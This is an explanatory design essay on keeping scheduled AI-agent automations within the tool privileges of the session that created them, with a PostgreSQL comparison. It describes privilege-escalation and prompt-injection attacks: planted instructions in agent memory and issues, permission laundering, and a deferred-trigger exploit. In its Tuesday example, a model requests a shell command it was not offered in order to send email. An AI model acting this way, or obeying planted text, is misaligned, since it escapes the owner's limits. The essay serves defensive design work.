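# Provenance-preserving automations: keeping an agent's stored and scheduled actions within the tool privileges they were authorized with

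## What changes when an agent's action is stored and run later

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that carries out the model's requests, such as reading a calendar, sending an email or running a command. Many agents can also store a request and act on it later, as when a user asks for a summary every Monday or a reply whenever a certain kind of message comes in. The stored prompt, script or action is an automation, and the time or event that starts it is its trigger. A provenance-preserving automation keeps, along with its text and schedule, a record of who created it and which tools that person's session could use.

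Someone may create an automation in a session with few tools, but the process that later runs it may have many. If nothing ties that process to the original session, a person with limited permissions can gain broader ones by scheduling a job. The remedy is to limit each automation to the tool privileges of the session that created it.

### How an agent gets its tools

A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out actions such as sending an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process for the company's model, Claude. An application, often called the host, sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model replies with a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. The host runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model continues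 from there. The loop normally ends when the model gives a final answer without requesting another tool. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, but the host still has to switch them on.

The host therefore has two places to impose a limit. One is the tool list, where it can leave a tool out. The sample code in *Least Privilege and Capability Containment*, a post on the personal blog notes.muthu.co, does this. It starts a read-only support session with a search tool but no email tool, so the agent cannot send an email in that session, however the user words the request.

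The host can instead offer the tool and check each call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an allow rule lets a call through, an ask rule requires a person's confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the call. Deny rules are evaluated first. Developers can also add scripts that inspect calls, but according to Anthropic, a script's approval does not override a deny or ask rule. The code editor Zed has similar settings, and the example in its *Tool Permissions* lets tools run by default but requires confirmation for the terminal.

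A run's privilege profile is the set of tools it may call, with any limits on their arguments. A profile might allow email only to addresses inside the firm, or a shell that works in a single folder. The host keeps the profile outside the prompt. The profile can change while the agent is working. For example, if someone edits Claude Code's rules in the middle of a turn, the change takes effect at the next tool call. This suits a live session, but a stored prompt carries no permissions, so the host that runs it later has to get a profile from somewhere else.

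### One job at three moments

Suppose a small firm has an office assistant that answers in two places. In a group chat that guests can join, it can read the calendar and post messages. In the owner's private chat it can do both of those things and can also send email and run shell commands, which means it can read, change or delete most of what the owner's account can reach. Call the two profiles G, for guests, and O, for the owner:

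G = {read calendar, post message}

O = {read calendar, post message, send email, run shell commands}

Both chats also accept requests to schedule a job. The count excludes scheduling because it only stores something for later. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set-up in its experiments, with a smart-home agent that serves guests and an owner and has tools for leaving messages and opening the front door.

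A guest now writes in the group chat, "Every morning at seven, post the day's meetings here, and email anyone who has two at the same time."

When the automation is created, the guest is present and the host knows which chat the request came from. The profile in force is G, so the assistant could not send the email immediately if the guest asked. The guest is the principal, a term that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses for the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations. The owner may be elsewhere, but someone in the conversation can still answer a question or fetch the owner.

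During storage, the job is a row in a database or a line in a file; nobody is present and nothing runs. This is probably the most important of the three moments, because the stored record determines what information the host will have at seven. A minimal record holds the text, the time and the chat to post in. The job works with only these, so ordinary testing would not reveal that anything is missing. A fuller record also holds the job's provenance: who created or changed it, in which session and with which privileges. The host may be unable to reconstruct this afterwards, since the session may have closed and the settings may have changed. Before the job runs, the owner might also connect a payment tool, the guest might leave the firm's chat, or somebody with access to the file might edit the text.

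At seven, the scheduler hands the stored text to the model. The run is unattended, so neither the guest nor the owner is there to answer a permission prompt. In the formal model of Ji and colleagues, a round of agent activity typically begins with a query made up of a user, a text and an agent. A timer supplies the text and the agent but not the user, so the host has to specify one. There are at least two candidates, the guest who asked for the job and the owner whose account the assistant runs under.

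If the record names no profile, the owner's is the convenient choice, because the scheduler already runs with the owner's access. When the job runs in the morning, the model receives an instruction to send email and a tool that can do so, and it sends the email. The guest has gained the tools in O that are missing from G, namely email and the shell. Nobody in the example had to trick the model or exploit a bug in the ordinary sense. The guest may have meant no harm, and might have assumed that an assistant that agreed to the job was allowed to do it. Scheduled jobs in the agent system OpenClaw have regained denied tools.

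An ask rule allows a tool call only after the owner confirms it. Suppose the owner's profile has such a rule for email, and a scheduled job tries to send a message at seven, when nobody is there to confirm. The host must refuse the call, hold the run until someone can confirm, or treat silence as consent. If it treats silence as consent, the scheduled job has more privilege than the owner's live session did, even though both have the same list of tools.

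### Older names for the problem

Computer security met this kind of failure long before language models, and four of its terms are useful here.

The first is ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and gives the Unix file system as an example. A program that wants to open a file gives the file's name but presents no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The scheduler in the office example works the same way. It uses the owner's right to send email on the guest's behalf without selecting that right, which comes with the account no matter who asked for the job. The notes.muthu.co post claims that most AI agents run on ambient authority, but this is one engineer's impression and isn't based on a survey.

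Ambient authority makes a confused deputy possible. A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than its caller and ends up using them for the caller. The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language, and the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save these statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

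Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for each file. He also finds the obvious patches inadequate. Refusing all names in the compiler's home directory could block users with legitimate access to files there, and checking only for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

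Hardy observed that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler a new permission. A stored job can go wrong in much the same way. If the host takes the job's profile from the account, each tool the owner adds to the account widens what the job could do, even though the job's text stays the same.

The scheduled case is worse than Hardy's because the user's authority may no longer be available when the action runs. Hardy's user was present when the compiler ran, so the system only needed a way to select that user's authority. By seven in the morning, the guest's session may have ended. If it has, and the host didn't save the guest's profile, the scheduler can only run the action under the wrong authority.

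Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Miller and colleagues cite Saltzer and Schroeder for it. The full morning job, including its emails, needs three tools, so running it with all four of the owner's tools breaks the principle. But least privilege alone doesn't rule out giving the job email access, because it limits privileges to what a task needs, and this task needs email. The objection is about authorization, since the guest never had the right to send email. An identical job from the owner could properly have email access.

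A capability is something a program holds that both identifies a resource and permits its use. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes it as an unforgeable ticket that proves the holder may access the object named on it. The idea dates from the 1960s, and Miller and colleagues list Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor, published as a design in 1966, among the systems built on it. Hardy's preferred repair for the compiler uses capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output instead of a file name. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

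Miller and colleagues conclude that trouble is generally likely when a system passes the name of a resource separately from the authority to use it. A scheduler that stores only text separates them. The guest's text specifies what to do, the owner's account supplies the authority to do it, and the scheduler first combines the two at execution. A host that stores the guest's profile with the text keeps the request and its authority together, even if its records are ordinary database entries rather than the capabilities of a purpose-built operating system.

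### Tool privileges and trust in text

When a stored action runs, it can have access to more tools than it did when it was created, and the model can place more trust in the stored text. These two changes are distinct but easy to confuse.

In the group chat, the host can mark the guest's sentence as coming from a guest. At seven, the same sentence may reach the model as the opening instruction of a fresh run, where the owner's orders usually appear, and the model may treat it as the owner's order. This can happen even if the tool list has not changed since the day before. It can also happen without a scheduler, when an agent looks up an old note. Ji and colleagues point out that an agent's memory works much like a database from which the system retrieves text, and that an attacker who plants instructions in such a database can steer the agent that later reads them. They demonstrated this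 kind of attack against IsolateGPT, a design that runs each tool in its own isolated compartment. In another test, they combined an owner's harmless request to read guests' messages with an attacker's order to open the front door. This attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist such instructions.

Provenance-preserving automation is mainly about tools. Tools are worth separating from text because a host can enforce a tool limit in ordinary code, however the model interprets the text. If the morning job runs with G and the model mistakes the guest for the owner, the job can still only read the calendar and post in the chat. If the host instead supplies all of O, whether an email goes out depends on the model's judgement, even when the host has correctly labelled the text as a guest's. Ji and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers got past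 defences that rely on a model's judgement.

A tool limit would still let the guest's job post the owner's private appointments to the group every morning, using nothing outside G. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation in a way that would cover this. For a user's query q, they take the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it, T_q, and count any action outside T_q as an escalation, even if the agent has permission to take it. On that definition, a scheduled run that had access to email and the shell but never used them would not have escalated, while one that posted a private appointment nobody had asked for would have. They acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance, whereas the host has the profile of the session that created a job, at least until the session closes.

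## The rule: an automation keeps the tool privileges of the session that created it

When someone creates an automation, the host determines which tools the creating session may use and stores that list with the job. In every later run, the host offers the model only tools on that list. The automation's tool privileges can therefore shrink between creation and execution, but they can't grow. We call this property capability monotonicity.

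Neither that name nor "provenance-preserving automation" seems to have a settled origin in published work, though similar ideas appear there. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "monotonic attenuation" for the property of capability systems that nobody can increase authority by passing it on. For stored state, the closest wording is in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep records between sessions. It lists five properties that such records should preserve, including authority monotonicity, scope non-expansion and provenance preservation, and it counts trigger conditions among the records. The survey coded 435 works and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving state than to governing it.

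### The two formulas

Treat a privilege profile as a set of permitted calls. Let P be the profile in force in the creating session and R the set of tools the job requests. The creation profile is

S = R ∩ P

At a later time t, the live ceiling L(t) is whatever the automation's owner and the system's policy allow at that moment. The effective profile, which is what the run may in fact use, is

E(t) = S ∩ L(t)

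P keeps the guest from storing a job that can use tools the guest doesn't have. R enforces least privilege, since a job that only posts messages doesn't need the rest of its creator's tools. Monotonicity would hold without R because P is already an upper bound. L(t) lets the owner revoke a tool from existing jobs.

The database company Snowflake sells a live ceiling of this kind, described in *Restricted Session Scope for agents*. It limits what an agent may do for a user and cannot add any privilege the user lacks. Nobody can loosen the limit from inside the agent's session. If an administrator changes its definition elsewhere, Snowflake applies the change at the next request, even in open sessions. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, repeats the intersection at each stage from the developer's declaration to the running agent, and signs each stage's limit so that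 the next stage can't alter it.

Intersection also works when a profile limits arguments. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) defines a capability as a type of effect and a test on the arguments, so a write permission might cover only paths inside one folder. Intersecting two such permissions requires both tests to pass. If S allows email within the firm and L(t) allows email only to the accounts department and its outside auditor, the run may email the accounts department but not the auditor.

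A host can enforce E(t) by checking each call against S and L(t) and refusing the call if either check fails. It doesn't need to decide whether one profile lies entirely inside another, which is much harder. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) studied that problem in *SchemaCaps* for the machine-readable descriptions of tools' arguments, where no method can answer it in every case. The existing checker they tested wrongly reported that one description lay inside another in 37 of 314 pairs where it did not. It is therefore safer to build a narrower profile by adding conditions to the old one than to accept a new profile and try to prove it narrower.

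### Automations that create other automations

When a run schedules a job, that run is the creating session, so the child's creation profile must lie within the parent's E(t) at the moment of creation. No chain of automations can therefore exceed the profile of the session that started it.

Suppose a session with profile P₀ creates automation 0, automation 0 creates automation 1 during one of its runs, and so on. Let Sₙ, Lₙ(t) and Eₙ(t) be the creation profile, live ceiling and effective profile of automation n. We claim that Eₙ(t) ⊆ P₀ for all n and t.

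For automation 0, S₀ = R₀ ∩ P₀, so S₀ ⊆ P₀. Its effective profile E₀(t) is S₀, possibly with some tools removed, so E₀(t) ⊆ P₀ as well.

Now assume the claim for automation n, and let it create automation n+1 at time u. The rule requires Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Eₙ(u), and by assumption Eₙ(u) ⊆ P₀. Therefore

Eₙ₊₁(t) = Sₙ₊₁ ∩ Lₙ₊₁(t) ⊆ Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Eₙ(u) ⊆ P₀

and the claim holds for n+1. By induction it holds along the whole chain.

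*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) contains the same induction for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load and that may call one another. That version doesn't model time, but the proof still holds when time is added because it places no conditions on the ceilings, which can rise, fall or differ between automations.

The child's limit needs to be E(t) rather than the parent's S. Suppose the owner withdraws the calendar before the guest's job creates a child job. If the child could draw on S, it would store the calendar permission. The ceiling would still block the calendar while both jobs belong to the same owner, but a child placed under a different account whose ceiling allows the calendar could use it.

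The formulas don't specify what happens to a child when someone deletes its parent. In *AgentCap* (2026), a design in which agents pass signed permissions to other agents, revoking one link in the chain disables everything below it, because the verifier checks every link for revocation. The verifier also compares each link with a snapshot of the parent's limits from the time of delegation. An owner who deletes a scheduled job probably expects its children to stop too.

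A set of permitted calls also cannot express a shared allowance. If a parent may send ten emails a day and creates five child jobs with the same limit, together they can send fifty a day even though each stays within the parent's profile. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore adds budgets and expiry dates to the subset test. Children that run at the same time must share what remains of the parent's budget, and none may outlast the parent's permission.

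### The office job over four mornings

The guest creates the morning job on Monday afternoon. Its text calls for three tools:

R = {read calendar, post message, send email}

The group chat's profile is G, so

S = R ∩ G = {read calendar, post message}

The host should tell the guest at once that the job won't be able to send email. On Monday the ceiling is the owner's full profile, O.

| Morning | Change since the last run | Live ceiling L(t) | Effective profile E(t) |
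|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | None | calendar, post, email, shell | calendar, post |
| Wednesday | The owner has withdrawn the calendar | post, email, shell | post |
| Thursday | The group chat has gained email | post, email, shell | post |
| Friday | The owner has restored the calendar | calendar, post, email, shell | calendar, post |

On Tuesday two meetings clash. The model has no email tool, so it requests a shell command that would send a message from the owner's account. The host never offered it the shell, but a model can still request a tool that isn't on its list. The host checks the request and refuses it because the shell is in L(t) but not in S.

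On Wednesday the morning job can only post, so the most useful message it can post is that it could not read the calendar. By Thursday a guest in the group chat is allowed to send email in a live session. The morning job still cannot send email, because S comes from the profile the chat had on Monday.

On Friday the job has a tool that it lacked on Thursday. This is consistent with capability monotonicity, which compares each run's tools with those available at creation, not with those of the previous run. *Progent* (2025), a system for restricting agents' tool calls, guarantees a stricter property called Monotonic Confinement, under which policy updates can only shrink the set of allowed calls until someone approves an expansion. An owner who restores the calendar by hand has arguably given that approval.

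Each simpler design would have failed on one of these mornings. A host that used only the ceiling would have sent the email on Tuesday, and a host that used only the stored profile would have read the calendar on Wednesday. A host that looked up the group chat's current profile before each run would have supplied an email tool on Thursday.

That last design has some merit, since the guest could ask for an identical job on Thursday and get one that sends email. But the guest may have left by then, and whoever gave the chat access to email was presumably thinking about the people in it and may not have known that the job existed. If the guest is still there and wants the emails, they can ask again in one message.

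### A published design for live requests

Assuncao (2026) describes a related rule for a single live request in *Monotone-Narrowing Multi-Layer Tool-Capability Downgrade at the Agent-SDK Boundary*, posted on Technical Disclosure Commons, where people publish inventions to establish them as prior art. It deals with agents that outsiders can reach through an untrusted channel, such as an inbound email address. In such an agent, one configuration mistake can turn a read-only diagnostics feature into a way to run code on the machine.

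In this design, the set of tools can only narrow as the request crosses three boundaries. At the first, the software intersects the operator's configuration with a fixed read-only list, so the configuration can remove tools from the list but can't add any. At the second, a check stops the request if the set is empty or contains a forbidden tool. At the third, the software development kit (SDK) that runs the agent, the design restricts which tools are available, adds a deny list and a programmed refusal, and forces a permission mode that doesn't allow changes.

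Assuncao singles out one defect at the SDK boundary. The SDK has one list of tools that run without approval and another of tools that are available at all, so a developer who shortens only the approval list leaves the dangerous tools available. Assuncao therefore has the tests inspect the options that the SDK actually receives. A scheduler needs the same test because its runs are unattended.

This design covers a request passing through layers of software, not a stored job. A scheduler that runs a job every morning starts a new request each time. Unless the scheduler reads S from the job's record, the narrowing starts again from the scheduler's own privileges, and the job can gain tools even if every layer works correctly.

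The creating session's profile can last for only one turn. *Taint-Triggered Turn-Scoped Tool Downgrade with Attachment-to-Execution Provenance Audit* (Assuncao, 2026), a companion disclosure, describes a system in which a turn that brings in a new untrusted attachment loses the tools for writing files and running commands, whatever the user's role. The tools come back on the next turn without an attachment. Suppose the model schedules a job during the restricted turn, perhaps because the attachment contained an instruction to do so. If the host computed S from the user's usual profile, the job would hold tools that the session lacked when it created the job. P therefore has to be the profile in force for the call that creates the automation.

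### What an implementation has to settle

People edit automations after creating them. Microsoft's *scheduled tasks* describes a product in which a user can change an existing task's instructions, its schedule or the agent that handles it. If a guest could edit one of the owner's jobs this way and the host left S unchanged, the guest would gain all the owner's tools by rewriting the job's instructions. When someone edits a job, the host should replace S with the intersection of S and the editor's profile. If the host used the editor's profile alone, an owner who corrected a spelling mistake in a guest's job would give that job access to the shell.

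An automation may also store the path of a script instead of the script's text. Anyone who can write to that file can then change what the job does without touching its record. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend their own software, ties a person's approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes that the person read. Any edit changes the hash and withdraws the approval. A hash protects only the files it covers, so a script that loads a second file can still change its behaviour. The damage a rewritten script can do depends on S. A script limited to the calendar and chat tools can act only through them, but a profile that includes an unrestricted shell puts almost no limit on what the script can do.

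Many schedulers have a "run now" button, and a guest who presses it on the owner's job may gain the use of the owner's email. The software company Harness has a strict rule that its agents' access is always a bounded subset of the triggering principal's. Under that rule, a manual run would get S ∩ L(t) ∩ the caller's profile. This prevents the confused deputy, but it also rules out arrangements that people want, such as letting a junior colleague start a report that only the owner's account can compile. The owner could reasonably permit such runs in the job's record if the caller chooses only when the job runs and supplies no text or arguments. The strict rule also can't apply unchanged to jobs triggered by events. A stranger whose email triggers a job has no privileges in the firm, so the intersection would be empty and the job could do nothing.

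If a stored profile names a group, such as "all tools", its privileges change whenever the group does, for example when the owner connects a payment service. Groups can also grow when a server is updated. Ameur and colleagues counted 907 added tools across 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The host should therefore expand a group into individual tools at creation and store the resulting list. A tool that arrives later is then outside S, even if it belongs to the group.

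A tool can gain powers without changing its name. In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server in the study, the tool for running commands accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a restriction on commands written for one shell no longer determined what could run. Ameur and colleagues found 580 changes that kept old calls valid, and 412 of these widened what some argument could contain. Many were harmless. Their own review found that at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects things such as where data goes or what the action targets. They present this as evidence that such changes happen, not as a rate for all servers, and the 84 cases that their name-based labelling flagged came from only six servers.

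A survey of eight MCP clients and scanners found none that asks users to approve a tool again when its arguments widen, though it could not determine the answer for two. Storing S as a set of calls, including the arguments that existed at creation, handles the Desktop Commander case. A call that chooses a shell was impossible when the job was created, so it isn't in S. A host that stores only tool names would allow the call.

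A server can also change what a tool does without changing its description, and none of the rules that Ameur and colleagues compared detects that. Adding one tool can also change what another can do. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may run software tests and has no network tool. Someone later installs a network service, and the agent configures the test runner to send its output there. The test runner was in the original profile, but using it now has effects outside the original bounds. *PACE* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against the origin of their arguments, increases a policy version number whenever a tool description, a grant or the connecting code changes. A scheduler could store such a number with each job and hold the run for review if the number no longer matches.

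When a host first adopts the rule, the jobs already in its database have no stored profile. Giving them whatever privileges the owner has would preserve the old weakness, while giving them none would stop them all. A mirrored copy of an OpenClaw code change, *fix(cron): add per-agent/session isolation for job visibility and mutations*, shows a lenient way to handle missing data. The change stops sessions from editing or triggering one another's jobs but, for backward compatibility, still allows both when a record has no ownership data. In the office, the host could run old jobs with G, its weakest profile, and give the owner a list of them to review.

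S can grow only through re-authorization. A principal who holds the missing tools adds them, and the host replaces S with the newly requested tools that are in that principal's profile. The induction then restarts with the approver in place of the first creator. Jobs the automation created earlier keep their old profiles.

The approval must reach the host through a channel the model can't write to. Otherwise a job could gain access to email by writing "the owner has approved email". PACE builds its permissions only from the user's authenticated request, so text from the model can't create or widen them. In L3M, an agent may grant permissions to its children but never to itself. *Lingering Authority* (2026), a design for coding agents, requires a logged grant for every privilege beyond the initial ones. A re-authorization can also have an end date, as Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents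 identity access and tool binding* (2026) advises putting time limits on roles, tokens and approvals.

### Harm inside the profile

A run can misuse a single permitted tool, as when the guest's job posts the owner's private appointments. It can also combine permitted calls to do damage that no single call would. *ChainCaps* (2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for cases such as an agent that reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary outside, with each step passing its own check.

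*ChainCaps* addresses this by attaching limits to data as well as to tools. Each value carries a record of where it may go, and a value made from several others may go only where all of them may go. If the agent may only display salary data, a summary combining that data with public news can appear on the user's screen but cannot be sent in a web request. In the office, the host could mark the owner's private appointments so that no text derived from them reaches the group chat. This works only if the sources and destinations are labelled correctly and the data moves where the host can monitor it. Judging how much a permitted output reveals is harder still. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* rates this as the hardest of its seven requirements to formalize, because existing methods can track which sources went into an output but not what a reader could infer from it.

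A job's output can also cause harm later, in someone else's session. Suppose Friday's run posts a shell command in the group chat with a request to run it. The following week, the owner asks the assistant in the private chat to catch up on the group. That session holds O, so the model may read the message and run the command, even though the job never went beyond S.

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports a demonstration of a similar attack, in which an instruction hidden in a GitHub issue re-entered an agent's context through its stored conversation history. The agent had permission to read that history and to send Slack messages, but the user had never authorized it to send information to the recipient named in the instruction. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats such cases as text changing its role over time, and concludes that stored descriptive text should need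 an explicit grant before it can direct a plan or a tool call.

*Conflux* (2026) goes further and limits each action to what every principal whose content influenced it may do. Under this rule, the owner's session could not run a shell command that the guest's message had influenced. This would stop the attack, but it might also block an ordinary request to email a client about something a guest had written, unless the host could show that the guest's words had not influenced the email. The guarantee also depends on a complete record of influences, including those that only affected which tool the model chose. A stored creation profile requires far less bookkeeping but also gives less protection.

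### Broken jobs and repeated approvals

The obvious objection is that the rule will stop useful automations from working. The guest's job can't send its emails on Friday even though the guest could send them by hand, and a job whose tool has changed may wait for a review that nobody has time to do.

Across the 565 upgrades studied by Ameur and colleagues, their most cautious rule, which treats every argument as potentially important, would have required 645 new approvals of existing tools. Requiring approval whenever a tool's argument description changed would have meant 1,197 requests, or 2,004 if changes to the written description also counted. Requiring it only when old calls stopped working would have meant 617 requests, almost as many as the cautious rule, while silently accepting the 412 widenings. Third-party servers account for 605 of the cautious rule's 645 requests, though they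 make up fewer than half of the upgrades. The official reference servers account for the other 40.

A stored automation would generate fewer approval requests than these totals, which cover every tool on a server. A job with a narrow S is affected only by changes to the few tools it uses. Every rule in the study also requires approval of the 907 added tools, but an existing automation doesn't need those approvals because new tools stay outside its profile until someone wants one.

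Defenders of the rule can reply that re-authorization makes each increase in privilege explicit. Under the rule, the guest's job gains email only if someone who holds that permission decides to extend it to the job, and the log records who did. Without the rule, the job gains email because of a change somebody made for another reason, and perhaps nobody notices. Progent's Monotonic Confinement formalizes this argument.

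The reply is weaker if people approve requests without considering them. Someone who faces a long list may well accept every request, and the log will then record decisions that nobody really made. Hosts can reduce this risk by asking for approval at the time of the change that requires it, such as when the owner connects a tool or installs an update, and by letting a job continue with the tools it still has.

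On balance, the rule seems worth its drawbacks where the creator has fewer privileges than the account that runs the job. The case is weaker for jobs the owner created. The owner already has access to every tool in the ceiling, so extending one of these jobs doesn't give one person another's privileges. For these jobs, the rule mainly protects against a tool or script that has changed since the owner last looked at it.

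## PostgreSQL: code stored by one user and run by another

Unix systems have long let users schedule commands with `at`, which runs a job once at a chosen time, and cron, which repeats jobs on a schedule. Both run a user's job under that user's account, so scheduling a job doesn't ordinarily give anyone another person's rights.

When a user submits a job, The Open Group's *at*, part of the standard for Unix-like systems, requires `at` to save the environment variables, the working directory and the file creation mask, which limits the permissions on new files. The job later runs in a new shell with no terminal attached, so nobody can answer a prompt. The system reads the programs and scripts that the commands call at that point, and it checks the account's current permissions whenever a command opens a file. The job therefore can't open a folder that an administrator has closed to the user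 since submission, but it can use one that has been newly opened to the user. In the rule's terms, `at` fixes the principal and applies a live ceiling, but it stores no creation profile.

This works well enough when each person has their own account. In the office example, the guest and the owner share the assistant's account, so running the job under that account doesn't separate the guest's privileges from the owner's. The database system PostgreSQL is a closer match, because its users can store code that other users then run, sometimes without knowing it.

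### Whose rights a stored function uses

Every PostgreSQL user acts through a role, an identity with a set of privileges. A superuser role bypasses almost all permission checks. Users can store functions in the database. By default, a function is SECURITY INVOKER, which means it runs with the privileges of whoever calls it. A function marked SECURITY DEFINER instead runs with the privileges of its owner, normally the person who wrote it.

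Either setting can be unsafe. Suppose Dana is an administrator with superuser rights and Colin is a clerk who may create his own tables and functions. Colin writes a function with the default setting and attaches it to one of his tables as a trigger, so it runs whenever somebody changes the table. When Dana adds a row to the table, the function runs with her rights and can give Colin access to the salary records.

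Next, Dana wants Colin to see the average salary without seeing anyone's pay. She writes a SECURITY DEFINER function that reads the records, calls a helper function to round the result and returns one number. Her code gives the helper's name but not its location, so PostgreSQL looks through a list of places called the search path, which the caller can change. Colin creates his own function with the helper's name, puts its location first in the search path and calls Dana's function. His helper runs with Dana's rights, which makes her function a confused deputy. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* quotes the PostgreSQL manual's advice that function authors set a search path that excludes any place where untrusted users can write.

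PostgreSQL's developers disagree about how much of this the database is responsible for. In *Blocking execution of SECURITY INVOKER*, Davis (2023) called the default setting dangerous, particularly for administrators, because code can be put in so many places where an administrator is likely to run it. Another developer replied that he was very sceptical of this framing.

Neither setting limits the code to the rights that both users have. Such a limit would have stopped both of Colin's attacks, but it would also have blocked Dana's salary function, which is a legitimate use. Harness's strict rule for manual runs likewise blocks a legitimate use.

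### A trigger that ran after the superuser's rights returned

PostgreSQL also must run users' code during maintenance. An index speeds up searches, and a user can build one on the result of a function, such as a surname converted to lower case. To rebuild that index, the server must call the function on the table's rows. Administrators start some maintenance by hand, and a background process called autovacuum does some automatically. Both usually have superuser rights.

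The developers had anticipated the obvious attack. Before calling such a function, the server switched to the role of the table's owner, and it switched back afterwards. It also ran the function in a sandbox, the "security-restricted operation", which blocked some actions that could affect the session later. But the sandbox didn't block work that the function put off until the end of the transaction, the group of changes that the database commits together. An attack could proceed like this:

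1. The attacker creates a table with an index that calls the attacker's function.
2. A superuser or autovacuum starts maintenance on the table. The server switches to the attacker's role and calls the function.
3. The function changes another table, which has a deferred trigger. PostgreSQL puts the trigger in a queue to run at commit.
4. The function returns, and the server switches back to the superuser role.
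5. The transaction commits, and the attacker's trigger runs as the superuser.

The server used whichever role was active at every step. The flaw was that the queue held the trigger but not the role that had queued it, like the minimal job record in the office example. The problem doesn't depend on a long wait, since the delay here may be only a fraction of a second.

PostgreSQL's *CVE-2020-25695* (2020) rates the vulnerability 8.8 out of 10. An attacker needed only permission to create non-temporary objects in one schema, a named area of the database. Users who couldn't update could turn off autovacuum and avoid certain commands, including ANALYZE, REINDEX and restoring from a pg_dump backup, although the database might soon slow down. The commands were safe on any object owned by a trusted user. PostgreSQL's release announcement (2020) described the problem as "quite old", and the fixes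 covered every supported version, from 9.5 to 13.

The fix stops code in the sandbox from queuing work to run at commit. According to *In security-restricted operations, block enqueue of at-commit user code* (Misch, 2020), index expressions and the queries behind materialized views (stored query results) can no longer fire deferred triggers. They also can't declare a cursor WITH HOLD, which keeps a query's results after the transaction and can also leave code to run at commit. PostgreSQL's *Release 13.1* (2020) describes the flaw as a leak in the sandbox. Blocking deferred work seems reasonable here, because a function that computes an index entry has little reason to leave work for later. A scheduler can't use this fix because its purpose is to defer work.

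### Storing the role with the queued trigger

A scheduler could instead record whose rights the queued work should use. PostgreSQL adopted this approach for triggers in general five years later. In *Wrong security context for deferred triggers?*, Albe (2023) showed the developers a short test. An ordinary role inserted a row, and the trigger ran immediately as that role. The role then deferred the trigger and inserted another row. The session switched back to a superuser before the transaction committed, and this time the trigger ran as the superuser.

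Albe at first couldn't imagine that this was a security problem. Tomas Vondra, another developer, asked how running code under the wrong role could not be one. Albe later described a narrow hazard in which a superuser switches to a weaker role to handle an untrusted table safely, then switches back before committing. He thought it unlikely that anyone would do this, and noted that the behaviour seemed to have gone unnoticed for decades.

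Joseph Koshakow, who reviewed the proposed change, questioned why only the role should go back to its earlier value, when tables, permissions and settings may also change before a deferred trigger runs. The rule for automations supplies a reason, though Albe didn't give it. Current permissions and settings can properly limit the action, but a change of role can also add privileges that the person who caused the action never had.

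Koshakow and Isaac Morland preferred to run triggers as their owners. The commit text in *PG 18 release notes draft committed* rejects that option because many triggers record the current user in an audit log, which would then always show the trigger's owner. Since version 18, these triggers run as the role that was active when the database queued them (PostgreSQL, 2025). The developers judged the change too large to add to older versions.

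PostgreSQL stores the role's identity, not a copy of its privileges, so the design resembles `at` more than a creation profile. If an administrator deletes the role before the trigger runs, Albe's patch stops with an error instead of choosing another role. The patch doesn't prevent somebody from editing the trigger's function after a privileged user has queued it, and the new code would run with that user's rights. Albe wasn't worried about this, because an attacker who controlled the table could have put the same code there beforehand. That argument is weaker for an agent's scheduled job, which may be stored for months after the owner last checked its text.

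### Replication under the table owner's rights

Logical replication copies changes from one database, the publisher, to another, the subscriber. On the subscriber, a background process applies the changes on behalf of the person who set up the subscription. If Colin owns one of the receiving tables, he can attach a trigger to it that runs when a change arrives.

Under the old design, the table owner's trigger ran with the subscription owner's rights, often a superuser's. PostgreSQL first responded, under CVE-2020-14349, by documenting that untrusted users shouldn't own such tables. Haas, in *running logical replication as the subscription owner*, objected that almost everyone who uses replication wants this arrangement. The developers then changed the default, so the process now switches to the table owner's role for each insert, update, delete or truncation. According to PostgreSQL, it also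 applies the security-restricted sandbox, except where the table owner could take on the subscription owner's role anyway.

An administrator can restore the old behaviour with the setting `run_as_owner = true`. The subscription owner then no longer needs permission to switch to each table owner's role, and the sandbox's restrictions no longer apply. But *Add a run_as_owner option to subscriptions* acknowledges that any table owner can then effectively take over the subscription owner's account. PostgreSQL's *Security* advises against the setting unless security between the database's users is not a concern.

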